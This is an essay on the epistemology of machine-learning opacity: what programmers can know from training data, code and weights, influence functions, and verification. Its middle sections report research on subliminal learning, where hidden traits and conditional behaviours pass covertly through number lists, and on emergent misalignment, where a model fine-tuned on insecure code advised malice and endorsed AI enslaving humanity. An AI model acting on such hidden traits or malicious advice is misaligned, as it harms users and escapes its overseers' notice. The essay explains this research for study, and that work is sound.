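If a statistical screen hides the learned function, it should hide it from programmers and outsiders alike. Lo argues roughly this, saying that insiders have no distinct advantage in understanding a complex model if outsiders have equal access to the training process. Hand-written code records what its programmers had in mind, and an outsider needs a lot of expertise and time to understand it as well as they do. In machine learning, most of the complexity is in the weights, which are as obscure to the people who trained the model as to anyone else. Even with a network of about a hundred neurons that recognises handwritten digits, a data scientist can make only educated guesses about which neurons respond to which pen strokes.

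According to Lo, insiders still know more than outsiders about how they collected the data, why they chose and configured the model as they did, and which input features they told it to use. Outsiders could learn these things if they had access, so he thinks governments should require independent audits of training. He expects these to be easier than audits of large hand-written systems because training code is short and mostly comes from standard libraries.

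The argument is persuasive about reading weights, but "equal access" covers much more than weights. A user of a commercial chatbot normally sees only its answers. In a comment on Schliesser's *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), a reader who works in operations research pointed out that changes to the training or to the software around a model can alter its results without warning to users. Someone inside the company can check whether the model has changed, run it with parts altered, compare it with earlier versions and look up which experiments failed.

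Lo's picture of training code is also out of date. The K2 Team's code fills 17 repositories, and to repeat the training an outsider would need enormous computing power as well as the files. So insiders are usually better placed, mainly because they can run more experiments. This fits the thesis fairly well, since they would still know the function by testing it.

The philosopher Schliesser writes that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a language model's output in real time. Speed is a poor test of opacity, as Creel had argued against similar remarks by Humphreys, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet people can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. More seriously, Schliesser doubts that anyone can always survey the steps afterwards either, and says that language models have no equivalent of an aircraft's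 flight recorder. Engineers could have something better in one respect, because they can replay the whole computation as often as they like if they keep the weights, the prompt and the random draws, and their machines repeat the arithmetic exactly. But they still wouldn't know what each part of the model is for, as a crash investigator does with the parts of an aircraft.

### Opaque in what respect

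Creel deliberately leaves out secrecy and illiteracy and asks what skilled people can fail to know about a computer system. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out, in the sense of the high-level rules that take it from input to output.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

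People can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, were supposed to compute, but found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results, which was a failure of structural transparency. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could discover this by reading the program, because the code itself can be flawless.

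A machine-learning system contains two algorithms, one that learns and one that results from the learning. Programmers can have functional transparency for the learning algorithm but lack it for the learned one. Creel therefore thinks tracing a network neuron by neuron is not enough. Someone who has traced every step for one image may still not see why the network classified it correctly or how much each neuron contributed. Tracing one path may also reveal little about the rest, since a program's simplest path might be the one that immediately prints an error message.

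Lo matches Creel's kinds of transparency with Burrell's kinds of opacity, and so places the mismatch in the running of the program. That doesn't fit Creel's account, on which people can have a complete record of a run and still not know the learned algorithm. Programmers have better access than outsiders to records of runs, but that access alone doesn't give them functional transparency.

Boge and Grünke distinguish how a machine learns from what it learns. Learning opacity, the subject of Stein and Raidl's paper, means not understanding how training brought the weights to their final values. Prediction opacity means not knowing which patterns the finished function uses. Boge and Grünke describe two experiments which show that researchers can reduce either one without reducing the other much.

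Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks with one to seven hidden layers (the layers between the first and the last) and tracked how much information each layer carried about the input and about the right answer. Information about the answer rose first. Then, in a much longer phase, the layers lost information about the input that was not needed for the answer. Other researchers have since found that this second phase depends on the fixed function each neuron applies, so it is not a general law of training. Even for these small networks, the experiment did not show which patterns in the input the networks ended up using.

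Chang and colleagues, who are physicists, trained a network to detect a hypothetical new particle in simulated collisions, then tested what it had learned. They reweighted the data so that one quantity, the mass calculated from the collision's products, no longer carried any information, and checked how much worse the network did. For one version of the particle, its performance fell to chance, so it had evidently relied on the mass. For another version, it stayed above chance until the physicists also removed information about the angles at which the products flew apart. They learned this without interpreting any of the network's weights, but they knew which quantities to try because they already knew the physics in the simulation. A programmer without that knowledge would have been less able to choose those quantities than an outsider who had it.

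Beisbart (2026, *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*) doubts that "opacity" refers to a single problem. He treats scientists' complaints, such as the difficulty of predicting what a model will do, as symptoms, and Humphreys's definition of opacity as a possible diagnosis. He concludes that opacity in Humphreys's sense affects some forms of machine learning but only partly explains the complaints, which also arise because researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models. "Opacity" could therefore be an umbrella term for several difficulties, or people could reserve it for a more specific problem that does most to explain them.

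Beisbart's second cause matters most to the statistical screen, because a higher-level description would let a programmer know a function's general behaviour without sampling. The word "screen" is about right if a large network has no description much shorter than its weights, but too strong if such descriptions exist and nobody has found them yet.

### Laplace's demon at the screen

According to Facchini and Termine, most researchers who try to make AI explainable implicitly hold a "received view", on which opacity is an intrinsic property of machine-learning systems. Boge and Grünke offer a way to test this view, using a more limited version of the demon Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, a vast intelligence to which the future would be as certain as the past. Their demon knows an algorithm's starting conditions, calculates far faster than any person and can analyse errors in the hardware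 and software. If a process is opaque to people but not to this demon, its opacity is contingent, meaning it depends on who is looking. The opacity is fundamental if no possible agent could know all the relevant elements.

Given the data and the initial weights, the demon could repeat and inspect every step of training, as a person can with the two-word filter. Boge and Grünke conclude that the opacity of the learning process is contingent. The demon could also run the finished network on all 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts and record the results. It would not need samples, so the fourth step of the argument would not apply to it.

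The demon might still not understand the network. Boge and Grünke borrow the physicist Richard Feynman's standard that people understand an equation if they can tell what its solutions are like without solving it. A complete list of outputs doesn't by itself give anyone that ability, although Boge and Grünke reasonably expect that such a powerful calculator would have an excellent basis for acquiring it. The demon also couldn't use the list to predict how many mistakes a spam filter will make next month, because this modest demon doesn't know what people will send.

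Boge and Grünke also describe a case that might defeat the demon. Suppose a well-trained network, running on data from a future particle collider, signals something that no theory predicted. Even someone who knew exactly how the network sorted the data would not know what physical process had produced them, and there seems to be no algorithm for deriving the process from that knowledge. Boge and Grünke call this model-opacity and speculate that it is fundamental. But it concerns the physics behind the data, and they argue that science done without computers faces the same kind of difficulty.

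The received view therefore looks wrong about the learned function itself, since the weights contain everything that determines its output for a given input. But human limits don't fully explain the opacity, because no computer anyone could build would get through those prompts either. Crooked Timber (2026) suggests treating this kind of ignorance as pragmatic, a trade-off between the value of an output and the effort of surveying the steps that led to it, while allowing that some opacity may be inherent. The same post notes that human minds are often opaque to one another in this sense. On the pragmatic view, the screen gets thinner whenever surveying gets easier, though for a big enough model it may never get thin enough to matter.

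### Epistemic distance

Programmers know some things about a model much more directly than others. The screen metaphor doesn't capture these differences of degree, because a screen is either there or not. A more useful measure is epistemic distance, which here means the number of fallible inferences between a programmer's evidence and a claim about the system.

Claims about the spam filter require different amounts of inference. The programmer needs almost none to say that its weight for "prize" is 0, since she can print the number. To say that it gives 0.38 to any message containing "meeting", she has to do a short calculation, which she could get wrong but can easily repeat. To say that a larger filter will sort 98 per cent of next month's mail correctly, she has to assume that people labelled the test messages correctly, infer that the filter will do as well on other mail of the same kind,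 and infer that next month's mail will be of that kind. If she says that the filter let a fraudulent message through because it mistook it for an invitation, she also needs evidence about what the filter responds to, and some reason to think that it responded to that in this case.

Distance therefore depends on both the claim and the person. As Lo maintains, an insider and an outsider who both have the weights are about equally distant from most claims about what the function does. An outsider who can only send prompts is further away, and has to infer even that the same model is answering today as yesterday.

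Counting inferences is a rough method, because people can divide the same reasoning into more or fewer steps, and the steps differ in strength. Ten independent inferences that are each 99.9 per cent reliable are all sound about 99 per cent of the time, which is much better than one inference that is 80 per cent reliable. This is why a programmer can usually ignore her distance from the machine instructions a compiler produces. A long distance makes a claim doubtful only if some of the steps are weak.

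How directly a programmer can know something can also vary a lot within what looks like a single subject. A programmer with the files can search them to find out whether a certain message was in the training data. Finding out whether that message led the filter to count the word "prize" against an email is harder, because she would have to establish what the filter would have learned without that message.

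## What programmers can know of their training data and its effects

Programmers can answer questions about the contents of a whole data set much better than questions about its effects, as is also true of a single message. Even someone who had read all the data could miss effects that no sentence in it suggests.

### Collecting, filtering and reading

Developers use programs to assemble training sets of trillions of tokens. A typical collection starts with a crawler, which follows links and saves the pages it finds. Other programs strip out menus and advertisements, identify the likely language of each page, delete near-duplicates and apply simple rules, such as rejecting pages that consist mostly of symbols. The remaining text still varies widely in quality, so many developers use a classifier to choose from it.

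To build FineWeb-Edu, a data set published in 2024, the company Hugging Face used a language model to score about half a million web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Its developers trained a smaller classifier to imitate those scores, ran it over the whole collection and kept the pages that scored at least 3, discarding about nine-tenths of the text. They know the threshold directly because they chose it. But no person decided whether any particular page should stay, and the developers have to test the classifier, like any other learned function, to learn what kinds of writing it tends to reject.

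Developers also use models to write training text, for example by turning web pages into exercises. Most of K2-Horizon's pre-training text came from broadly similar pipelines. The K2 Team can read the pipelines' code, but software generated most of the words.

The 15.1 trillion tokens of that text amount to roughly 11.3 trillion words, since a token is about three-quarters of an English word. One person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 86,000 years to read them all. Ten thousand people reading eight hours a day could divide the text and finish in about 26 years, but each would have read only a small part of it and would have to rely on the others' accounts of the rest. DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens would take more than twice as long to read.

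Searching is far quicker than reading, and for some questions it is just as good. A program can find every occurrence of a phrase in the whole collection, and if it finds none, the phrase is not there. It is harder to establish that a large model lacks a behaviour. But a search only covers wordings that someone thought of. To find out whether the data contain instructions for forging a passport, in any words and any language, programmers need a classifier or a sample. If they read 3,000 documents chosen at random and find no such instructions, the rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, by the rule of three divided by n. That would be ten million documents in a collection of ten billion. They could also use a language model to check every document, but they would then be relying on another learned function.

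### Why data are never raw

Even a programmer who read all of the training data would be reading the results of other people's decisions. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues against the belief that machine learning lets scientists draw conclusions from data without any theory, where "theory" includes ordinary background knowledge of a subject. No measurement records everything, so somebody has to decide what to record and in what form, for instance whether to record a quality in categories or in degrees. A table of numbers is not evidence of anything until people specify what the numbers stand for. Andrews draws on the philosopher Sabina Leonelli, who concluded from long study of scientific databases that some prior understanding of the subject shapes all data.

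The spam filter's labels, for example, have only two values, so using them assumes that a message is either spam or not, whoever receives it. A shop's newsletter may be welcome to one customer and a nuisance to another, and the label records only the opinion of the person who marked the message. FineWeb-Edu depends on a similar decision. Its makers told the scoring model to look for material suitable for schoolchildren, partly to stop highly technical pages from crowding out everything else, so a good research paper could get a low score.

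Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, accept that data carry theoretical assumptions but deny that the people who build a model need to know any theory. They imagine a network, Netty, which an engineer has trained to detect signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The engineer can retrain Netty to find arthritis in images of knees without learning anything about knees, as long as the new images have a similar format. They call such work theory-indifferent. The finished model is "theory-infected", in their term, because it inherits assumptions from the data set, but they regard preparing the data as a separate job that other people usually do first.

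This division of labour fits scientific work with shared data sets better than language models, whose developers often build their own data pipelines. Where it does hold, it makes the programmer's position worse. Netty's engineer can reach high accuracy without knowing how doctors decided which knees counted as arthritic. If the doctors consistently overlooked early cases, the network will probably learn to overlook them too. Testing won't reveal the mistake if the same doctors labelled the test images. Termine and colleagues describe the infection as asymptomatic because the engineer sees no sign of it while building the model, but it may still affect patients.

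The contents of data can still be known. People made the decisions behind the data and could have written them down, as good curators do. But the files alone do not contain those decisions, just as the text of Naur's compiler did not contain all the reasons for its design.

### The effect of one example

The effect of an example is the difference between the model that training produced and the model it would have produced without that example. Anyone can work this out for the two-word spam filter by retraining it with the example removed. The original run ended with weights of 0 for "prize" and −0.5 for "meeting". Without the third message, the invitation from the prize committee, the weights would have been 0.25 and −0.25. The invitation therefore lowered each weight by 0.25.

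The second message was legitimate and contained "meeting" but not "prize". If the programmer leaves it out, "meeting" ends at about −0.28. But "prize" also changes, from 0 to about −0.03, because the filter now gives the invitation a higher probability of spam and so makes a larger correction when it turns out to be legitimate. A message can therefore change how the filter treats a word that the message doesn't contain. This model is small enough that we can trace the reason in a few lines of arithmetic, but in language models, data can have much bigger effects on matters they don't mention.

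### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. A program discarded any reply that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples. The student never received the instruction about owls, but it named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time when asked for its favourite animal, according to Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. A student whose teacher had no such instruction did so 12 per cent of the time, so training on number lists alone was not the cause.

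Cloud and colleagues also had language models examine the lists, but the models could not reliably detect the trait. The effect largely depended on the order of the numbers, since shuffling them across the replies sharply reduced it. It also seemed to require that teacher and student come from the same base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls*, for instance, that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

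There is a mathematical reason to expect a shared starting point to matter. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student whose weights someone has changed by a small amount, Δ. Let J be the table of slopes that tells how the outputs on the number lists respond to each weight. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. If the training program reduces the squared difference, its first step changes the student's weights by

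ηJᵀJΔ

Multiplying this by Δ gives η|JΔ|², which cannot be negative. So the student's first step never goes against the teacher's change, and normally goes partly in the same direction, whatever the lists are about. The argument would not apply if the two models had started with unrelated weights.

The argument covers teachers with altered weights, but the owl teacher had only an instruction. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain that case by a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They calculated the vector as the average difference between the teacher's activations with and without the instruction. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, the resulting number lists had almost no effect on students. When they added the vector without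 the instruction, students acquired the trait. Steering could not make a Qwen model favour four of the 16 animals they tried, including raccoons and giraffes, and students did not pick up those preferences from number lists either. Researchers can therefore predict fairly well which traits will transfer, but they have to experiment on the model, because reading the lists would not help them.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, are more sceptical. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In one of their experiments, the untrained Qwen model named wolves 8.9 per cent of the time. A student at rank 32 did so 50.4 per cent of the time when its prompt began with the same standard introduction as in training, but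 only 12.9 per cent without it. The effect faded at very low and very high ranks, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did produce subliminal learning when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model, a Pythia with 160 million weights. They also tested whether the teacher and student must share a base model. For each pairing of base models, they trained many students, along with control students that learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. They then counted the students that were more likely than any control to name the target animal.

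| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every pairing produced far more such students than chance would. Transfer through number lists therefore doesn't strictly require a shared base model, but it is much weaker without one. Tang and her co-authors had to train two of the models for the comparison themselves, because they discovered that published models supposedly made from different starting weights had in fact used the same ones, which shows that even the people who release a model can be wrong about how they made it.

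To find which part of the lists carried the preference, they also kept only a count of how often the biased teacher began its lists with each number, then drew new numbers at random to match those frequencies. These artificial lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. This fits badly with *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which treats the teacher as effectively a random network and predicts that small changes to the data will destroy the signal. A programmer could tabulate such frequencies exactly in a few minutes, but the table would contain only numbers and no reference to an animal.

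Skills and conditional behaviours can also pass from teacher to student in this way, as a favourite animal can. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in phrases, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions, after removing anything about letters or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting rose from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same questions, scored 26.6 per cent. In another experiment, a teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student was trained only on numbers, but answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and for none with men's.

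The data contains the information in some sense. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an automated search that recovers an approximate version of the teacher's hidden instruction from the teacher's output. But the search needs a language model as well as the data, and a person with only the lists could read them for years without suspecting that the instruction involved an owl.

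### Emergent misalignment

Sometimes a careful reader would notice that something is wrong with the data but badly underestimate its effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the reply contains an undisclosed security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. In conversations unrelated to programming, it also gave malicious advice and recommended that AI should enslave humanity, behaviour that Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, it gave answers of this kind about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none.

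*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two controls for the finding that fine-tuning on insecure code made a model broadly malicious. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for teaching purposes. A reviewer who checked only the code would have found the two insecure data sets equally bad, although only one made the model malicious.

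Other researchers have since reproduced the effect in many models, even with LoRA adapters of the lowest possible rank. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still dispute the cause. One popular explanation is that the model has learned to play a malicious character, since a person who secretly sabotages other people's programs probably behaves badly in other ways.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think this leaves out too much. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and used the original model's activations to measure how far each was from the average training example. After fine-tuning, prompts close to the training data drew the most malicious answers. Over 12 combinations of model and data set, the correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. In the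 original models it was −0.07. Models instructed to act evil showed no such consistent pattern, though one might expect them to behave like the fine-tuned models if fine-tuning simply switched on an evil character.

The correlation is impressive, but it describes averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer of the network gave the best result, so distance must predict any single answer less well. When Li's team added a few random tokens to a prompt, the malice of the answers could change considerably, and distance failed to predict the change. Another language model judged the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of a human reader. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* mentions that the rate reported by the usual method can change substantially if someone scores the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

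We may learn more about reading data from a simpler experiment by Li and colleagues, who rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. The change of format cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 per cent. Few people checking a data set for danger would have expected format to matter so much.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Programmers may therefore learn to anticipate such effects, but they would still need the model as well as the data. They would also have to know to check for malice, which Betley's team discovered by accident.

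### Influence functions

The simplest way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it, but retraining a large model for each of billions of documents is impractical. Influence functions, which statisticians developed decades ago, estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang brought them into wide use in machine learning in 2017.

Suppose training has found the weights ŵ that minimise the empirical risk, R(w). Now give example k a little extra importance, ε, so that the training program minimises R(w) + εLₖ(w), where Lₖ is the loss on that example. The weights will move by some small amount, Δw. The slope is zero at a minimum, so

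∇R(ŵ + Δw) + ε∇Lₖ(ŵ + Δw) = 0

The slope of R was already zero at ŵ. After a small move it is about HΔw, where H is the Hessian, a table that records how fast each slope changes as each weight changes. In the other term, ε is already tiny, so we can ignore the move. This leaves HΔw + ε∇Lₖ(ŵ) ≈ 0, and therefore

Δw ≈ −εH⁻¹∇Lₖ(ŵ)

The gradient on the right is the pull that example k exerts on the weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, allows for how firmly the other examples hold the weights in place. To find the effect on some quantity q, such as the loss on a new message, we multiply by the gradient of q:

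Δq ≈ −ε∇q(ŵ)ᵀH⁻¹∇Lₖ(ŵ)

Setting ε to −1/n removes the example altogether.

Suppose a model consists of one number, w, and has to fit the prices 2, 4 and 9. If the loss on each price is half the squared error, the best w is the average, 5, and H is 1. The gradient for the price of 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. The formula predicts that removing this price will change w by (1/3) × (−4), or about −1.33, to 3.67. The actual new value is 3, the average of 2 and 4. The predicted change is in the right direction but only two-thirds of the right size, because removing one price in three is a large change to the data. With 1,000 prices, the estimate would be off by only 0.1 per cent.

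Most of the assumptions in this derivation fail for large networks. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. Many combinations of weights make almost no difference to the loss, so H may have no inverse, and researchers add a constant to its diagonal to give it one. The table would also be enormous, with about 1.4 × 10²³ entries for K2-Horizon's largest model. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights, using a compressed approximation that treats parts of the network separately. They noticed that a text's estimated influence fell almost to zero if it gave two key phrases in the opposite order from the prompt, which a reader looking for relevant documents would hardly have predicted.

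Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in 2021 that, when checked against retraining, the estimates were often badly wrong for deeper networks. Bae and colleagues argued a year later that the formula tolerably estimates how a finished model would change if its training continued for a while with the example's importance altered and a penalty for large changes. That may be useful, but it isn't the effect the example had in the original training. Single-example estimates also mislead when the training data contain repetition. If ten documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, although the model could not state the fact if all ten were removed.

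### Matching text to text

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, avoids these difficulties because it does not estimate influence. It finds stretches of a response from one of the institute's OLMo models that also occur word for word in the training data. It can look up a phrase among trillions of tokens within seconds because it uses an index that sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. OLMoTrace keeps the longer and rarer matches and shows the user the documents they came from.

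A match proves that the phrase was in the training data, which is about as direct as knowledge of such a large collection can be. But it does not prove that the matching document caused the response, and the tool's makers warn against that inference. The same phrase may occur in thousands of other documents, or the model might have produced it even if it occurred in none. The lack of a match does not rule out influence either, since the model could have learned the same point from a paraphrase or a text in another language.

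Subliminal learning shows the difference. If a student model wrote a paragraph praising owls, a tool of this kind might well find matching phrases from bird-watching sites in the pre-training data, but it would not find the number lists that led the student to choose owls.

### Attribution that survives retraining

A claim about the effect of training data is most convincing if people change the data, train again and get the predicted result. But two runs with different random draws produce different models anyway, and this difference can easily be larger than the effect of one example. MAGIC, a method that Ilyas and Engstrom published in 2025, deals with this by keeping the order of the data and the random draws fixed. It then calculates how a small change in each example's importance would have carried through every update of that run. They found that its predictions agreed almost perfectly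 with actual retraining when they removed a small share of the data, whereas the predictions of earlier methods often correlated only weakly with the results. But the method needs a separate pass back through all of training for each output it explains, which is a lot of computation for a model that took 450,000 updates to pre-train.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used a method that needs less compute. Their training data were 19,990 lists of numbers between 0 and 999, drawn uniformly at random, so there was no teacher whose preference could be transmitted. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on all the numbers. They then scored each number by comparing the gradient for predicting it with the gradient for naming the elephant, instead of other animals, as the model's favourite. The score predicts whether training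 on a number will push the model towards elephants or away from them. They then trained fresh copies of the original model on the same lists, but left some of the numbers out of the loss.

The original model named elephants 17 per cent of the time. When Long and Paulo ignored the 27 per cent of numbers with the most anti-elephant scores, the rate rose to 80 per cent. When they ignored the most pro-elephant numbers instead, the rate fell to almost zero. Ignoring numbers at random left it between 18 and 21 per cent. These are averages over five training runs. Most of the other 16 animals followed the same pattern, though the rate for polar bears hardly changed. This is a preliminary result on a small model, but few attributions have passed such a clear test.

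It also suggests why reading the data could not have been enough. The numbers came from a random number generator, so they have nothing to do with elephants. They tend to promote elephants only in combination with a particular model, and the most effective numbers differ between models, even those trained with the same recipe but different random draws and data order. Long and Paulo are unsure why the method works. When they calculated the scores from the original model, before it had trained on any of the lists, ignoring the anti-elephant numbers raised the rate to only 25 to 28 per cent. They therefore had to train a model on all the numbers before they could find the ones that mattered most.

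## What inspecting code, weights and the training process reveals

Reading the training data gives programmers a poor idea of what a model will learn, but those who build the model can also inspect its code, its weights and the course of training. How much they learn from this depends on what they want to find out.

### The source code

Jenna Burrell audited a small spam filter in the 2016 article that distinguished three forms of opacity. The filter was a linear model that gave each word in its vocabulary a weight and added the weights up, as the two-word filter does. Its code contained no list of suspicious words, so Burrell had to look at the weights. Some of the largest belonged to ordinary words such as "our" and "click". People tend to recognise spam by its genre, such as the sales pitch or the letter from a stranger with a fortune to share, but this filter didn't even use the order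 of the words. Hua and Raley (2023), in *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code*, quote Burrell's conclusion that explaining its decisions imposes "a process of human interpretive reasoning on a mathematical process of statistical optimization". Burrell could see exactly how the filter arrived at every score, but she couldn't find a reason of the kind people give, and there may not have been one.

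In *Machine Learners* (2017), the sociologist Adrian Mackenzie argues that what machine learners write "cannot be read textually or procedurally as programs might be read". He points out that program code is a poor place to look for the difference between a game console and AlphaGo, Google's system for playing the board game Go. According to the reviewer Klausner, Mackenzie prepared for the book by learning machine learning himself and working through its literature.

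Hua and Raley took this as a challenge and read the code of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its source folder holds five files. They call the file that defines the network core code. Two others let people use the network by printing its output as text. Hua and Raley call these ancillary code because other developers can replace them without affecting the model's predictions. The last two files, which translate between words and numbers and draw tokens from the model's probabilities, fall between core and ancillary code.

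Hua and Raley found the ancillary code easy to follow. They noticed, for instance, that setting the number of samples to zero makes the program generate text until someone interrupts it or the computer runs out of memory. The core code was harder, and they concede that GPT-2's network is easier to study as mathematics than as a program. They compare reading the code without the weights, which are downloaded separately, to digging up a machine that has no energy source. The comparison slightly overstates what the code contains, since a machine without power still has all its parts, while the code lacks the weights that distinguish GPT-2 from any other network of the same shape.

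Reading ancillary code can settle some questions about a whole system, whatever the model does. The text adventure game AI Dungeon originally ran on GPT-2, and its code replaces any of 114 swear words with asterisks unless the player turns the filter off. Anyone who reads that code can tell, without testing the model or knowing anything about its weights, that those words will not appear on the screen while the filter is on, provided the filter has no bugs.

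Even plain code can mislead a careful reader about its purpose. Hua and Raley also studied This Word Does Not Exist, a program that uses GPT-2 to invent words and define them. It has a blacklist of 5,763,399 words and phrases, which they took for a filter against hate speech. They were puzzled to find "more complex" and "and guards" on it. Yet they mention in a note that the program also uses the list to score creativity, with listed words lowering the score. The list is therefore more likely a record of existing words and phrases, which a dictionary of invented words has to avoid. The code shows exactly what the program does with the list but not the programmer's reason for including it, as Naur would have expected.

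Code also contains the training objective, and a mistake there can matter a great deal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes one made at OpenAI. A code change reversed a sign, so training rewarded the text that people rated worst. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Anyone who had spotted the wrong sign could have predicted that the ratings would get worse, but to predict what the model would write, they would also have needed to know what the raters disliked.

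A complete language model needs little code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT (2023) defines the network in about 300 lines and trains it in another 300. If a programmer trains it on a megabyte of Shakespeare, it produces imitation Elizabethan dialogue. If she loads OpenAI's published weights instead, the same network code runs GPT-2 and produces modern prose on almost any subject. Apart from the weights, only a few settings change, such as the number of layers. Karpathy's microgpt (2026) trains and runs a tiny model in about 200 lines, without any software libraries. A programmer could memorize either program and still not know what kind of text a trained copy would write.

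Commercial training code is much longer, as the K2 Team's 17 repositories show. But most of the extra code prepares data, spreads the work over many machines and runs tests, so someone who read all of it would learn a lot more about how the model is produced but little more about the model itself.

### Publishing the code

Legal scholars and campaigners have often proposed that organisations publish the source code of systems that make decisions about people. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing the code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that such a system is fair.

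Reading code isn't sufficient, partly because experts miss things. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming error. It sat in public code for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding that kind of error failed to detect it. Reading code is still useful, especially alongside tests. If an analyst can establish from the code that a program treats a whole class of inputs identically, a single test covers the entire class. This is seldom possible with a learned function because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, the source code exposes only the learning method, not the rule learned from the data.

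Published code also doesn't prove that anyone used it, or show how many times they ran it. The operator of a computerised lottery can run a fair program repeatedly until the people they favour win. Kroll and colleagues discuss this risk for the American immigration visa lottery, but it could happen in machine learning too. A company could train the same model with 50 different random draws, release the one that did best on a well-known test, and publish code that doesn't reveal the other 49.

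An authority may not need to publish its rules to prove that it followed them. Before making any decisions, it can publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a rule without revealing it. Later it can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince outsiders that it applied that rule in every case, while still keeping the rule secret. The same technique could show that a company's answers came from a particular set of weights, but not that the weights were any good. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that applying a rule consistently doesn't make it a good rule.

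In a later article, *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable, since people can always understand a system through its design, purpose, inputs, outputs and effects, and whoever deploys it has decided that it is fit for some purpose. This is a good answer to a company that blames a mysterious algorithm for its decisions, but it is less helpful to an engineer there who wants to know what the model will do with a prompt nobody has tried. Policy seems to have moved in Kroll's direction. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, AI transparency efforts have shifted away from disclosing source code and data.

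### Proofs from the weights

Anyone with the file can print a model's weights, but a single weight means little by itself. Many networks use a fixed function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

If a programmer doubles every weight that leads into one of these neurons and halves every weight that leads out of it, the network's outputs stay exactly the same, because ReLU(2z) = 2ReLU(z). So two networks can produce the same outputs even if a weight is 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other.

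Taken together, though, the weights determine everything the network does, and people can sometimes prove general facts from them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give the example of a network with one input, x, and two ReLU neurons, whose output is

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

If x is positive, the first term is x and the second is 0, so the output is x. If x is negative, the first term is 0 and the second is −x, so the output is 0 − (−x), which is also x. The output therefore always equals the input, and we know this without testing any of the infinitely many possible inputs.

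The proof works by cases. Each ReLU is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs 0. Once we know which ReLUs are active, the network is just linear arithmetic, which a standard method called linear programming can check quickly. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ones. Katz and colleagues worked on networks with 300 ReLUs each, which have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

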